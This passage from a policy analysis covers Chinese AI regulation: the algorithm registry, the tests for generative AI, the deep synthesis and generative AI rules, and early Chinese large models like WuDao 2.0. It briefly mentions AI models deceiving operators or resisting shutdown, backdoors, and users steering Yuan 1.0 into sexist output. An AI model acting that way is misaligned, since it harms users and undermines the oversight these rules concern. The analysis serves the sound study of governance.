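The clauses on prices, addiction and the option to turn recommendations off are mostly ordinary consumer protection. Researchers in Europe and the United States had proposed several similar measures, according to the CSIS commentary. Creemers also saw a paternalistic view of morality in the rule, which may explain why regulators thought they should intervene when people spent too long on an app. These measures can still reduce public anger, but a government without a censorship system could have adopted many of them.

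The worker clause is hard to classify as either political control or economic protection. It addresses a real grievance among riders, but it also became law after a public outcry, while police were detaining people who led strikes over similar problems. The wording would have been much the same whether officials acted out of concern for the riders, fear of unrest or both.

Bundtzen (2022) is harsher, arguing in *What China's Sweeping Algorithm Regulation means for Digital Governance Globally* that China is "hijacking" the language of digital governance to tighten its control of online discussion. This describes the content clauses well but is less convincing for the clauses on delivery times and prices, which mainly restrict companies. Sheehan's distinction is more useful: the rules give people some protection from companies but none from the party-state.

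Concern for social stability explains much of the rule only if "stability" covers almost anything that might make people angry. A definition that broad is little help in predicting which harms a regulator will choose. Public visibility is a better predictor, since Toutiao's vulgar stories, delivery riders' deaths and unfair prices had all attracted complaints before the drafters dealt with them.

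The rule has no provision aimed at severe harm from a highly capable model, which had attracted no such complaints. Under Article 23, regulators sort services by their influence on public opinion, type of content, number of users, importance of data and degree of interference with users' behaviour. The criteria don't include the capabilities of the underlying model. Article 8 requires companies to check their models and the results regularly, which could have been a starting point for addressing such harm, but the dangers it mentions are addiction and overspending.

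Enforcement reflected the same mixture of concerns. In April 2022 the regulator told its provincial offices to begin a campaign to implement the rule, according to DigiChina's *Notice on Conducting the ‘Clear 2022 Comprehensive Governance of Algorithms’ Special Action* (2022). The four agencies that signed the rule began another campaign in November 2024. Its targets included information cocoons, manipulated lists of trending topics, the treatment of delivery workers and higher prices for regular customers, according to TechNode's *Chinese authorities issue notice to regulate online platform algorithms* (2024).

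## The algorithm registry

The rule on recommendation algorithms also created a registry where companies file details of algorithms that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. The filing form is good evidence of what officials wanted to know. Its questions were mainly about data, personal information and "security", and none of the known questions were about how capable a model was.

### Which companies had to file

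Article 24 in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022) requires a company to file if its service has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities". The rule does not define either phrase, but the cyberspace regulator had done so in an earlier rule on security assessments. According to DigiChina's *New Rules Target Public Opinion and Mobilization Online in China* (2018), the services covered include forums, microblogs, chat rooms, short videos and livestreams, as well as any other service that lets people express opinions publicly or could incite them to "engage in specific activities". Most apps that let people post would qualify.

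A company that has to register an algorithm must file within ten working days of starting the service. It reports its name, the type of algorithm, where it uses the algorithm and what it proposes to publish, and attaches a self-assessment. Officials then have 30 working days to respond. If the papers are complete, they must issue a filing number, which the company displays in its app. Article 25 lets officials reject an incomplete filing but doesn't mention rejecting one because of problems with the algorithm itself.

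The algorithm registry was formally a record-keeping system. China has many such registries. Sheehan mentions ones for construction projects, published books and the colour of each car.

### What companies file in private

The public part of a filing is usually a single page with six short answers. *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du 2022) gives the example of the "hot search" list on Weibo, a social media platform. Weibo said it added up how much people searched for, discussed and spread a topic, then multiplied the total by an "interaction rate coefficient". Sheehan and Du point out that an outsider could almost have guessed this.

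The regulator collects much more than it publishes. Sheehan and Du worked out part of the private form from screenshots in a user manual on the registry's website.

| Published | Filed privately |
|---|---|
| Name and type of algorithm | Name and source of every dataset used to train it, open-source or self-built |
| The product that uses it and its purpose | Whether the inputs include biometric data, such as faces, or other personal information |
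| A brief, non-technical account of how it works | A security self-assessment |
| Filing number | Sections on the algorithm's "strategy" and on its risks and how the company prevents them |

Companies do not seem to have handed over the algorithms themselves or their code, although some early commentary assumed they had. Sheehan attributes the secrecy of the rest to concern about trade secrets.

The self-assessment is the hardest item to interpret because its title uses the word *anquan*, which can mean either "safety" or "security". Sheehan thinks companies probably modelled it on the assessment in the 2018 rule, which covers whether a company checks users' real identities, keeps logs, stops illegal information from spreading and can help the police and state security. The 2018 assessment also covers "the risk of losing control over social mobilization", which refers to crowds rather than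 machines. Sheehan and Du suggest that the newer assessment could also cover misuse of generative AI, or attacks that trick a model with specially designed inputs.

Officials may not have understood everything they received. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by Sheehan, reported that the regulator's staff "displayed little understanding of the technical details" of algorithms at one meeting, and that ByteDance's representatives resorted to metaphors and simplified language. This was only one meeting, but the account is consistent with the regulator's earlier reliance on CAICT's engineers. Sheehan and Du saw the registry partly as a way for officials to learn what they didn't know so they could ask better questions later.

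### The first filings and Meituan's algorithm

The regulator published its first list on 12 August 2022, according to The Star's *China regulator says Alibaba, Tencent have submitted app algorithm details* (2022). The law firm Linklaters noted in *China’s first batch of algorithm filings revealed* that the list covered 30 algorithms from 24 companies, all in consumer services.

The list, *境内互联网信息服务算法备案清单（2022年8月）* (2022), shows how broadly companies and officials interpreted the condition for registering. Seventeen of the 30 algorithms personalise what people see, including one that recommends parenting tips. Tencent registered an algorithm that orders news stories using an "intervention strategy" (干预策略), and Baidu registered one that finds and deals with illegal posts. Only two are in the category for generating content. One edits users' pictures and videos on the app Kuaishou, and the other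 turns voice messages into text.

Entry 9 is the algorithm that Meituan uses to dispatch its delivery riders. According to the list, it calculates when an order should arrive and matches the order with a rider. Meituan stated in its fuller public filing that it used the longest of four time estimates. Caixin Global's *Meituan Offers Glimpse Into How Takeout Delivery Times Are Set* (2021) had described this method in more detail eleven months earlier. A machine learning model makes the first estimate from the order and from local supply and demand. The other three are "protection times", based on conditions in the city, on how long each stage of a delivery takes, and on distance.

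Its competitor Ele.me wrote that it would not use the minimum delivery time and described how riders could ask for longer in difficult conditions (Sheehan and Du, 2022, *How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations*). Both companies seem to have used their filings to answer the public criticism of 2020.

It isn't obvious why either company had to file. Sheehan and Du say the rule's coverage of dispatch algorithms forced them to, but Article 24 applies only to services that can sway opinion or mobilise people. Sending riders across a city could be read as mobilising people, but it is hardly what the drafters of the 2018 definition had in mind. The regulator may have looked at the whole app, or the companies may have filed to be safe. Either way, the registry came to include an algorithm that had caused a public scandal but did not select news.

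### A large model that nobody outside the company uses

A company that finished training a large language model in spring 2022 and used it only in its own laboratory would not have had to file anything, however capable the model was. The rule covers "generative or synthetic" algorithms, but Article 2 applies it to companies that use them to provide internet services, and the ten-day filing period in Article 24 begins when the service starts.

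The 2018 rule set an earlier deadline for its own security assessment, though one still tied to a launch. Companies had to submit the report before they put a new service or technology online.

If the company then released the model as a public chatbot, it would almost certainly have had to file, since people could use the chatbot to produce and spread opinions. The requirement would have been less clear for a version sold only to other businesses.

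The registry therefore missed some frontier-model risks altogether. An unreleased model could be stolen, or behave dangerously during training or internal use, before the regulator could require a filing. This gap supports the explanation based on duties better than most of the evidence from this period, because the regulator's power came from its control of online services and its registry covered only those services. But other governments weren't registering unreleased models in 2022 either, so a different Chinese agency might well have left the same gap.

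### Where the idea came from

The earliest public proposal for an algorithm registry that Sheehan found came from the legal scholar Liu Deliang in 2016. At a forum on a student's death following a medical advertisement on Baidu, Liu called for a registry that would include Baidu's search algorithm. He argued that without one, neither regulators nor the public could tell whether Baidu had altered its results to make money. In 2019 he told the newspaper *Legal Daily* that companies should have to disclose their algorithms publicly.

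The idea for the registry may also have come from New York City, where the mayor had ordered city agencies to disclose the algorithms they used to make decisions. The resulting directory describes each algorithm's purpose and data. One entry covers a model for assessing teachers, which compares their students' results with predicted results. An expert pointed to this directory while the cyberspace regulator was consulting on its rule. New York's directory helps residents monitor their government. The Chinese registry's public pages look similar, but the registry covers private companies and gives the state far more information than it gives the public.

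Neither source is certain. Sheehan doesn't report that Liu's proposal reached the drafters, and one expert's suggestion among perhaps a hundred may have had little influence. Chinese officials also had a simpler precedent. The bureau that later became the industry ministry had set up the country's first website registries, and the cyberspace regulator had created one for blockchain services in 2019, so the regulator could have thought of an algorithm registry without help.

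### How filing came close to a licence

The 2023 rule on generative AI told companies to follow the existing filing procedure. In practice, officials built a second procedure beside it, according to Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*. Bit Wise is a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk who interviewed Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. They described the original registration as largely a formality. The new one, for chatbots, image generators and other generative AI aimed at the public, was much harder:

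1. The company usually completes the ordinary registration first.
2. It submits a self-assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
3. It gives the regulator's provincial office test accounts, so that officials or outside contractors can question the model before release.
4. If they don't like the answers, the company adjusts the model and tries again, sometimes several times.

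The lawyers disagreed on some points, including whether the company or the regulator starts the process and how much the provincial offices do themselves. They agreed that content control came first in the tests.

Scholars have disagreed about whether registration amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that many firms only had to register their security assessments and did not need a licence. Sheehan thought regulators were treating registration more like licensing, because they withheld acceptance until a model satisfied them. For public chatbots, the evidence that Bit Wise collected favours Sheehan, because a company can't launch until officials are satisfied, even though it can't formally fail.

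By August 2024 the regulator had accepted 190 models. It does not publish how many are still waiting. The news outlet 36Kr counted 305 models in China that May, about 45% of them registered. This share is weak evidence of how strict officials were, because academic institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have planned to release them.

The change brought the regulator in before launch rather than two weeks after it. As before, a company could keep a model in its laboratory without filing. But officials now had access to new chatbots before the public did, and could have used that access to look for dangerous capabilities as well as forbidden opinions.

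### The tests for generative AI

In October 2023, the national standards committee for information security published a draft of the tests that a generative AI service should pass before filing. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023) translates *anquan* in the title as "safety", although the committee's own English title uses "security". The committee issued a finished technical document in February 2024, and a formal national standard followed in April 2025, translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). The standard took effect on 1 November 2025, and most of its numbers are the same as in the draft.

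| Test | Draft, October 2023 | National standard, in force from November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | Blacklisted if over 5% is illegal or "unhealthy" | Not used if over 5% is illegal or "unhealthy" |
| People check at least 4,000 training items | At least 96% acceptable | The same, for each type of data |
| Software checks at least 10% of training data | At least 98% acceptable | The same |
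| The model's answers | At least 90% acceptable | The same |
| Size of the question bank | At least 2,000 | At least 2,000, updated monthly |
| Building on another company's general model | Allowed only if that model is on file | No such condition |

The draft also required a model to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. The questions it should answer included some about China's political system, history and national heroes, so a company could not pass by having its chatbot refuse every question about politics. The 2025 standard keeps both sets of questions, with at least 500 in each.

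Both versions list 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as subversion, separatism, terrorism, violence and pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination. Five are commercial violations, such as copyright infringement, and seven are harms to other people's rights, such as defamation and invasion of privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services like medicine. The question bank must have at least 50 questions on each of the first 17 risks and at least 20 on each of the others.

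No item on the list mentions help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or a model that deceives its operators or resists shutdown. An examiner might catch instructions for a weapon under terrorism or "other content prohibited by laws". But the examiner judges whether an answer contains forbidden material, not what the model could help someone do.

The pass mark would also be a poor safeguard against rare but severe harm. Under the draft, a model could give unacceptable answers to all 50 terrorism questions in a bank of 2,000, lose only about 2.5 percentage points, and still pass if it did well on the rest.

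The 2025 standard pays more attention to technical security than the draft did. It says companies should look for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, and monitor users' inputs for attacks. CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly.

The cyberspace regulator's staff wrote these tests with other organisations. The list of drafters begins with the China Electronics Standardization Institute, which belongs to the industry ministry, and includes Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek, whose models would have to pass the tests. These organisations had the expertise to test for more than content. But according to its introduction, the standard is mainly for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, the same criterion the regulator had used since 2018.

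## From the deepfake rule to the generative AI rule

The cyberspace regulator's rules for chatbots grew out of its attempts to control face-swapping videos. It issued a short rule on fake audio and video in 2019, a longer one on "deep synthesis" in 2022 and a rule on generative AI in July 2023. Six other agencies signed the 2023 rule, including three whose main interest was developing the technology. The final rule was much milder than the draft the regulator had published alone in April, and neither version dealt with frontier-model risk.

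### The face-swap scandals of 2019

The word "deepfake" comes from the Reddit username of a person who used AI in late 2017 to put famous women's faces on the bodies of pornographic performers. In China, the technology became widely known in February 2019, when a man calling himself "Face Change Bro" (换脸哥) posted a clip from a 1994 television series in which he had replaced the face of one actress, Athena Chu, with that of another, Yang Mi. Sheehan reports that the clip set off arguments about copyright, actors' incomes and the ethics of AI. Its creator deleted it and apologised within two days.

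The legislature reacted first. It was already revising the civil code's section on "likeness rights", which let people control the use of their image. In April a subcommittee added a ban on violating those rights through "information technology fabrication", and explained that "some ministries" had asked it to deal with face-swapping.

In August a company released Zao, an app that put users' faces into film clips. Within days it was the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store, and critics were warning about privacy and misinformation. In November the cyberspace regulator, the Ministry of Culture and Tourism and the broadcasting regulator issued their provisions on online audio and video. These banned using deep learning to create or spread fake news, and required a conspicuous label on "false audiovisual information" made with the technology. Sheehan thinks the provisions were probably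 a "slapdash" response to Zao. They left unclear which applications they covered and what a proper label looked like.

The legislature had treated a face swap mainly as a wrong against the person whose face it used. The regulator, in its official Q&A of December 2019, put national security and social stability ahead of individual rights. Yet the two scandals had involved an actress and a novelty app, not a forged speech by a politician. The regulator fairly clearly interpreted the new problem in terms of its own duties, but it may also have picked up the political worry from abroad. Almost every early article on deepfakes in Chinese state media cited American research, and American researchers were already worried about disinformation.

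### Tencent's new term

Tencent, which runs the messaging app WeChat, also owned streaming services, a film studio and successful online games. It could use AI-generated images and voices in all of them, so a harsh rule on deepfakes would have been expensive for Tencent.

In May 2020 Tencent's policy institute published a report on AI-generated content. Its researchers called it "amateur and unscientific" to describe all such content as deepfakes, and proposed the more neutral term "deep synthesis" (深度合成). They acknowledged the risks of fraud, misinformation and election interference, and discussed ways to detect fakes. But they argued that the technology did not threaten world order, and that governments should be tolerant and prudent and not rush to regulate it.

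According to Sheehan, the term "deep synthesis" had never appeared in Chinese state media before. When the Party's Central Committee called for rules in December 2020, it still wrote "deepfakes" (深度伪造). The cyberspace regulator published a draft in January 2022, translated in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions* (2022). In the accompanying note, the regulator wrote "deepfakes" when quoting the Central Committee's instruction and "deep synthesis" everywhere else. Nobody outside the process knows how the new term got into the draft. Tencent may have lobbied for it, or officials may have found it useful.

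The change may have partly backfired on Tencent. A rule on deepfakes would mostly have concerned faked faces and voices. "Deep synthesis" also covered music, photo repair and computer-generated text, and the draft explicitly included "question-and-answer dialogues". Sheehan allows that officials may have planned a broad rule anyway. The project had started with face-swapping, but the draft covered chatbots ten months before ChatGPT appeared.

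### The rule of November 2022

The regulator's leadership adopted the final rule on 3 November 2022. The heads of the regulator, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security signed it on 25 November, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It took effect on 10 January 2023. The science ministry did not sign it, although the final text, unlike the January draft, requires companies to have a system for "science and technology ethics review" (科技伦理审查). The earlier rule for recommendation algorithms also included ethics review, the science ministry's policy area, and the ministry did not sign that rule either.

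The political duties were familiar. Services had to follow the "correct political direction", and nobody could use them to make fake news, harm the country's image or disturb economic and social order. Companies had to check users' real names, review users' inputs and the system's outputs, and correct rumours.

The labelling requirements were more specific to the technology. A service had to put an unobtrusive mark on everything it generated or edited. If the result might confuse or mislead the public, the service also had to add a conspicuous label. The conspicuous label applied to cloned voices, swapped faces and text from software that imitates a person. The rule banned anyone from removing the marks. Labelling is still regulated separately. In March 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued further rules, *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated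 by Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

A company whose tool could edit faces or voices had to remind users to tell the person whose face or voice they were editing and get that person's separate consent. The company did not have to check that users had done so.

The rule distinguished companies that offer a service from "technical supporters" (技术支持者), which supply technology to such a service. A developer whose model ran inside someone else's app would normally be a technical supporter. The draft had put both groups in one category with the same duties, but the final rule gave technical supporters fewer duties. The table follows the text of the *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, checked against the Chinese text on the State Council's website.

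| Duty | Company offering the service | Developer supplying a model to it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political direction, real names, review of prompts and results | Yes | No | Whenever the company offers a service |
| Unobtrusive mark | Yes | No | All generated or edited content |
| Conspicuous label | Yes | No | Content that might mislead the public |
| Secure training data; regular review of algorithms | Yes | Yes | Whenever the company offers or supports a service |
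| Reminder about consent | Yes | Yes | Tools that edit faces, voices or other biometric information |
| Security assessment of the model or tool | Yes | Yes | Tools that generate or edit biometric information, or objects and scenes that might affect national security or the country's image |
| Filing with the regulator | Yes | Yes | Services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, and their suppliers |

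None of these duties depended on a model's general capability. The same obligations applied to a language model that could write working malware and one that could write only simple poems, provided both ran in similar apps. The security assessment came closest to examining a model itself, but whether one was required depended on the kind of content the model produced. A simple face-swapping program needed an assessment under this provision, while a far more powerful model that generated only text might not have.

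### Why the rule was out of date within months

When ChatGPT arrived, China's deep synthesis rule already covered it on paper. The authorities still told Tencent and the payments company Ant Group to keep the chatbot off their platforms, and by 11 April 2023 the cyberspace regulator had published a draft of a new rule on nearly the same technologies. According to The China Project's *China's draft regulations on generative AI, with Kendra Schaefer and Jeremy Daum*, Daum, who translates Chinese law, had identified the deep synthesis rule as the draft's direct ancestor.

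*China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) gives several reasons why officials found the older rule insufficient. They had designed it for deepfakes, and the labels it required suit a fake video better than a paragraph of text. The new models could also do many things, whereas a face-swapping app does one. The older rule also applied only to services provided over the internet, which left out generative AI that ran offline.

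The first reason is the most convincing. A label helps someone who might mistake a fake video for a real one, but a chatbot user already knows that a machine is answering and can still get a false or forbidden answer. The 2022 rule required companies to review results, but it barely regulated how a model learned to produce them. Its provisions on training data covered only security and personal information.

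These reasons have little to do with severe harm. A regulator worried that a general model could help someone cause such harm would also have found the 2022 rule inadequate, but would probably have written a different replacement.

### What the April draft demanded

The cyberspace regulator issued the April draft alone. Its Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau seems to have led the work, instead of the Bureau of Cyber Rule of Law, which apparently drafted the 2022 rule.

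DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) shows how much further the new draft went. Generated content had to be "true and accurate". Companies had to be able to guarantee that their training data was true, accurate, objective and diverse, and the data could not contain anything that infringed intellectual property. If a model produced something unacceptable, the company had three months to prevent it from happening again, through further training or similar methods.

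No developer of a large language model could confidently promise this. These models are trained on huge amounts of internet text, much of it wrong or copyrighted, and their answers are sometimes made up. Retraining can make a particular bad answer less likely, but it is hard to guarantee that rewording the question won't bring it back.

The draft also treated a company that offered its model through a programming interface as a provider, with a producer's responsibility for the content. Under the 2022 rule, the same company might have been only a technical supporter. The final version still counts these companies as providers, but only when the service is for the public.

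### What changed by July

The public could comment on the draft until 10 May, according to Sun and Zeng's *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*. The cyberspace regulator's leadership approved a final version on 23 May. The other six agencies agreed to it, and the heads of all seven signed it on 10 July. It took effect on 15 August as "interim measures". The official order at the start of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) lists the signatories.

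| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final measures, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Issuing agencies | Cyberspace regulator | The same, with the planning commission (NDRC), the science, industry, education and public security ministries, and the broadcasting regulator |
| Accuracy of output | Must be "true and accurate" | Take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Guarantee truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Take effective measures to improve them; use lawful sources |
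| Unacceptable output | Prevent a repeat within three months | Stop it, correct the model and report it; no deadline |
| Security assessment and filing | All services for the public | Services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| Profiling of users | Banned | No explicit ban |
| Overreliance and addiction | Protect all users | Protect children |
| Fines in the rule itself | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None |
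| Support for the industry | One short article | Provisions on chips, computing power, public data and new applications |

The draft required companies to guarantee accuracy, so a single invented answer could put a company in breach. Under the final measures, which require companies to work to improve accuracy, a company can defend itself by showing that it took reasonable steps. Angela Huyue Zhang (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, compares this to a change from strict liability to negligence.

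The final measures also exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The law firm Han Kun (2023) reads this exemption as covering both research and internal use. It also covers many products sold only to other businesses, which is why Zhang considers it so important.

The final measures' exemption for internal research may be less of a retreat than it appears in English. In DigiChina's translation, the draft covers the "research, development, and use" of generative AI products as well as services for the public. The Chinese sentence (研发、利用生成式人工智能产品，面向中华人民共和国境内公众提供服务的) more naturally describes people who develop or use these products in order to serve the public. On that reading, the draft never covered purely internal research, and the final measures only made this explicit. The explicit wording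 still helped laboratories, because an ambiguous clause leaves the decision to officials.

The rules on political content changed much less. Companies still have to uphold "core socialist values", and the final measures add two prohibited results, damage to the national image and damage to social stability. The list now refers to content that other laws already prohibit, which is somewhat narrower than the draft's ban on anything that "may upset" economic or social order. But the cyberspace regulator kept the substance of its oldest power, control over content, while dropping most of the demands that were technically difficult or expensive for companies.

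### How much the development agencies explain

Zhang sees the final text as a compromise after hard bargaining, and as a sign that officials who wanted to develop AI had prevailed over those who wanted strict control. In this account, the science ministry, the industry ministry and the planning commission acted as a counterweight to the cyberspace regulator. The changes fit this account, since the provisions on chips, computing power and shared data belong to those agencies' fields, and the final measures add a citation of the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress, which the science ministry oversees.

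However, the new signatories were only one of several things that changed that spring.

The regulator had several reasons to soften the draft, any of which could have been enough without pressure from another ministry. Companies and legal scholars had publicly criticised it. The economy was weak, with youth unemployment above 20% in June, and the government wanted to reassure investors after its campaign against technology companies. American export controls had made advanced chips harder to buy. On 28 April, less than three weeks after the draft appeared, a Politburo meeting led by Xi called for attention to developing general AI (通用人工智能) and to preventing risks. The regulator's official Q&A on the final measures listed this instruction first among its reasons.

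Chen and Xu argue more generally in *State, society, and market* that commercial and social interests shape Chinese AI rules, along with the state's concern for its own survival. The history of this rule supports at least the commercial part of their argument. Tencent had asked for a "tolerant and prudent" approach in 2020, and the final measures promise much the same thing. Chinese officials often use that phrase about new industries, so the similarity is weak evidence of Tencent's influence, but it does show how far the regulator had moved towards what companies wanted.

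The 2022 rule also became milder between draft and final version, although neither the science ministry nor the planning commission signed it. The draft had set fines of up to 100,000 yuan and told services to stop transmitting unlabelled content at once. The final version dropped both provisions and required conspicuous labels only where content might mislead people. The industry ministry had joined by then and may have asked for some of these changes. Still, the regulator seems to have had a habit of publishing a strict draft and then relaxing it, so it would be wrong to credit the wider group with every concession in 2023.

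The promotional provisions are better evidence of that group's influence. Neither the recommendation rule nor the deep synthesis rule had similar provisions, and a content regulator had little reason to write about sharing computing power. Signing also gave the agencies a practical role, because Article 16 requires each of them to manage generative AI within its own field. The cyberspace regulator could therefore no longer treat the subject as its responsibility alone.

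### Growth or frontier-model risk

The wider group of agencies mainly added a concern for growth. According to the official Q&A, generative AI had caused problems with false information, violations of personal information rights, data security, and bias and discrimination. The final measures do not address models that evade human control or help people build weapons, and they set no capability threshold above which a developer has to do more.

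The closest either version came to frontier-model risk was a phrase in the April draft, which the content regulator published alone. The draft required companies to suspend or end service to users who misused it, and its examples of misuse included "writing malicious software" alongside spam and malicious comments. The final measures, which the development agencies also signed, dropped these examples. They refer only to illegal activities, which would include most malicious software, and let the company respond with a warning.

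Anyone who expected a broader set of agencies to take a broader view of risk would be most disappointed by the science ministry's part. The ministry had finally signed a binding AI rule, but the rule did not include its expert committee's calls for research on more advanced AI and for human control. It also left out ethics review, which was in both of the earlier rules that the ministry had not signed. Companies offering generative AI services still faced ethics review under the deep synthesis rule, but the ministry missed the opportunity to extend that review to frontier models. The leadership had announced a restructuring of the ministry that March, which may have left it with less influence or less attention for the rule.

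This makes it harder to blame the gap on the cyberspace regulator's control of the drafting. When other agencies joined, they added their own priorities, and frontier-model risk was not among them. That may be because none of the seven agencies was responsible for looking for dangerous capabilities. Timing explains the gap less well here than it did for the 2017 plan or the 2021 rule, because OpenAI had released GPT-4, a considerably stronger model than the one behind the first ChatGPT, four months before the agencies signed.

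The legal scholar Zhang Linghan also argued for growth on security grounds, welcoming the final measures in the magazine *Caijing* under a headline that called failure to develop "the greatest" lack of *anquan* (最大的不安全), here meaning security. On this view, a country that fell behind in AI was in more danger than one that developed it too freely, and the exemption for research was itself a security measure. Zhang, who cites the article, worries instead that lenient rules will lag behind the technology and lead to accidents or even disasters. Article 3 of the final measures, in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), provides for managing services by category and grade, and Article 16 requires the responsible departments to write the detailed rules. Those departments could use capability as one basis for grading, but only for services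 offered to the public.

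## Large language models before ChatGPT

Chinese laboratories had been building large language models for over two years when the cyberspace regulator drafted its rule on generative AI. For most of that time, no published rule required officials to examine these models before laboratories trained or released them. The best-known model of the period, WuDao 2.0, came from an institute that the science ministry helped to fund.

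### WuDao 2.0

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) presented WuDao 2.0 at its annual conference on 1 June 2021. According to *Chinese AI lab challenges Google, OpenAI* (Du, 2021), the academy said the model had 1.75 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. That was ten times as many as GPT-3, which OpenAI had announced a year earlier. In demonstrations, WuDao wrote essays and classical Chinese poems, captioned pictures and drew new ones. The academy also said that parts of the model had beaten OpenAI and Google systems on tests of matching images with text.

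The academy's larger aim was artificial general intelligence (AGI), and its chairman, Zhang Hongjiang, told the conference that the way to reach it was "big models and big computer".

Most of the known support came from the state. *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023) describes the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) as a nonprofit institute sponsored by the science ministry, the Beijing city government and the city's Party committee. VentureBeat's *China's massive multimodal model highlights AI research gap* reported that the city alone gave BAAI 340 million yuan (about US$53 million) in 2018 and 2019. The ministry's share is not publicly known. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua University professor, led the team of more than 100 scientists, which had access to China's supercomputing clusters. BAAI's corporate partners included Baidu, ByteDance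 and Meituan.

WuDao 2.0 was less impressive than headlines suggested. Ding and Xiao found that it was a series of separate models, including one Alibaba had built with Tsinghua, rather than a single system that could do everything shown in the demonstrations. No paper clearly describes the 1.75-trillion-parameter version, so outsiders can't judge what it could do. The main language model in the series, which does have a paper, came in versions with 11 billion and 198 billion parameters.

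The parameter count was also a poor guide to ability. The largest Chinese models used a "mixture of experts" design, in which only a small part of the network processes any given piece of text, so developers could add parameters with little extra computation. By Ding and Xiao's figures, Alibaba's M6-10T of October 2021 had nearly sixty times as many parameters as GPT-3 but used less than a fiftieth of the training computation.

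### Who could have reviewed it

In June 2021 the cyberspace regulator had not yet published a draft of its rule on recommendation algorithms. Its 2018 rule on security assessments applied to services for the public, not to training models in a laboratory. CAICT's new tests for trustworthy AI were voluntary and covered only products.

The science ministry did not issue detailed rules for ethics review until more than two years later, but it was funding part of the academy's work and could have attached conditions, such as tests for harmful uses or limits on who received the model. There is no public sign that it did, though the terms of its funding are not public.

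The academy therefore set its own terms of use. Users of its WuDao platform had to accept an agreement that prohibited harmful content, but when Ding and Xiao applied for access in January 2023, nobody screened them. For GLM-130B, a later model that the academy built with Tsinghua and the company Zhipu, applicants had to describe their background and how they planned to use it.

The academy's 200-page review of work on large models, which listed nearly a hundred authors, contained copied text in more than ten sections. In 2022, the academy admitted the fault and referred the case to independent experts. Chinese science had an established procedure for investigating plagiarism, but not for investigating a model that might be dangerous.

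### The other Chinese models

Ding and Xiao studied 26 large Chinese models from 2020 to 2022. Their list is incomplete but includes the most important models by size and training computation. Public laboratories helped develop many of them.

| Model | Announced | Developers | Parameters | Outside access in January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α | April 2021 | Huawei, Peng Cheng Lab, Peking University and Recurrent AI | 207 billion | None that Ding and Xiao found |
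| WuDao 2.0 | June 2021 | BAAI, with Tsinghua, Alibaba and others | 1.75 trillion (announced) | User agreement, no screening |
| Yuan 1.0 | October 2021 | Inspur | 245 billion | Application with background and purpose |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | December 2021 | Baidu and Peng Cheng Lab | 260 billion | Baidu's platform for the ERNIE series, no screening |
| GLM-130B | August 2022 | Tsinghua, BAAI and Zhipu | 130 billion | Application with background and purpose |

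At least one of these models matched GPT-3 in training computation, which is a better measure than parameter count. Inspur reported 4,095 petaflop/s-days for Yuan 1.0, against about 3,650 for GPT-3. (One petaflop/s-day is the computation done in a day at a quadrillion calculations per second.) Others used much less. Huawei's team stopped training PanGu-α early, at about 800 petaflop/s-days, and Alibaba cut the training of its PLUG model from a planned 120 days to 35.

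Developers discussed ethics or governance in the papers or announcements for 12 of the 26 models, more than some Western commentators had assumed. They most often discussed bias, misuse and environmental harm. Inspur's researchers showed how a user could steer Yuan 1.0 into making sexist statements about women's fertility and social status. The M6-10T team tried to remove hate speech, terrorism and pornography from the training data, admitted that some would remain, and recommended restricting access to models trained on less familiar data.

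"Misuse" in these papers mostly meant fake news and other harmful content. Loss of human control was not among the main subjects, even though some developers were aiming for general intelligence. The paper on WenLan 2.0, another model in the sample, has "Towards artificial general intelligence" in its title, but the risks Ding and Xiao report from it are prejudice and fake news. The survey has no separate count for severe risks, so a few papers may have mentioned them in passing. Ding and Xiao also warn against taking the papers' ethics statements at face value.

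### The Beijing AI Principles

BAAI released the Beijing AI Principles, one of the clearest early Chinese statements about advanced AI, on 25 May 2019, two years before WuDao 2.0. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, led the drafting. Tsinghua, Peking University and two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences endorsed the principles, as did an industry league that included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, according to Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019).

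Most of the fifteen principles in the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* concern familiar subjects such as privacy, fairness and jobs, but the last, on long-term planning, encourages continuous research on the potential risks of AGI and of "superintelligence", meaning AI that surpasses people. TechNode's *Beijing AI Principles a step in the right direction* (2019) credited the drafters with naming these risks, in contrast to the OECD's blander principles, but found no concrete steps for carrying out the Beijing principles.

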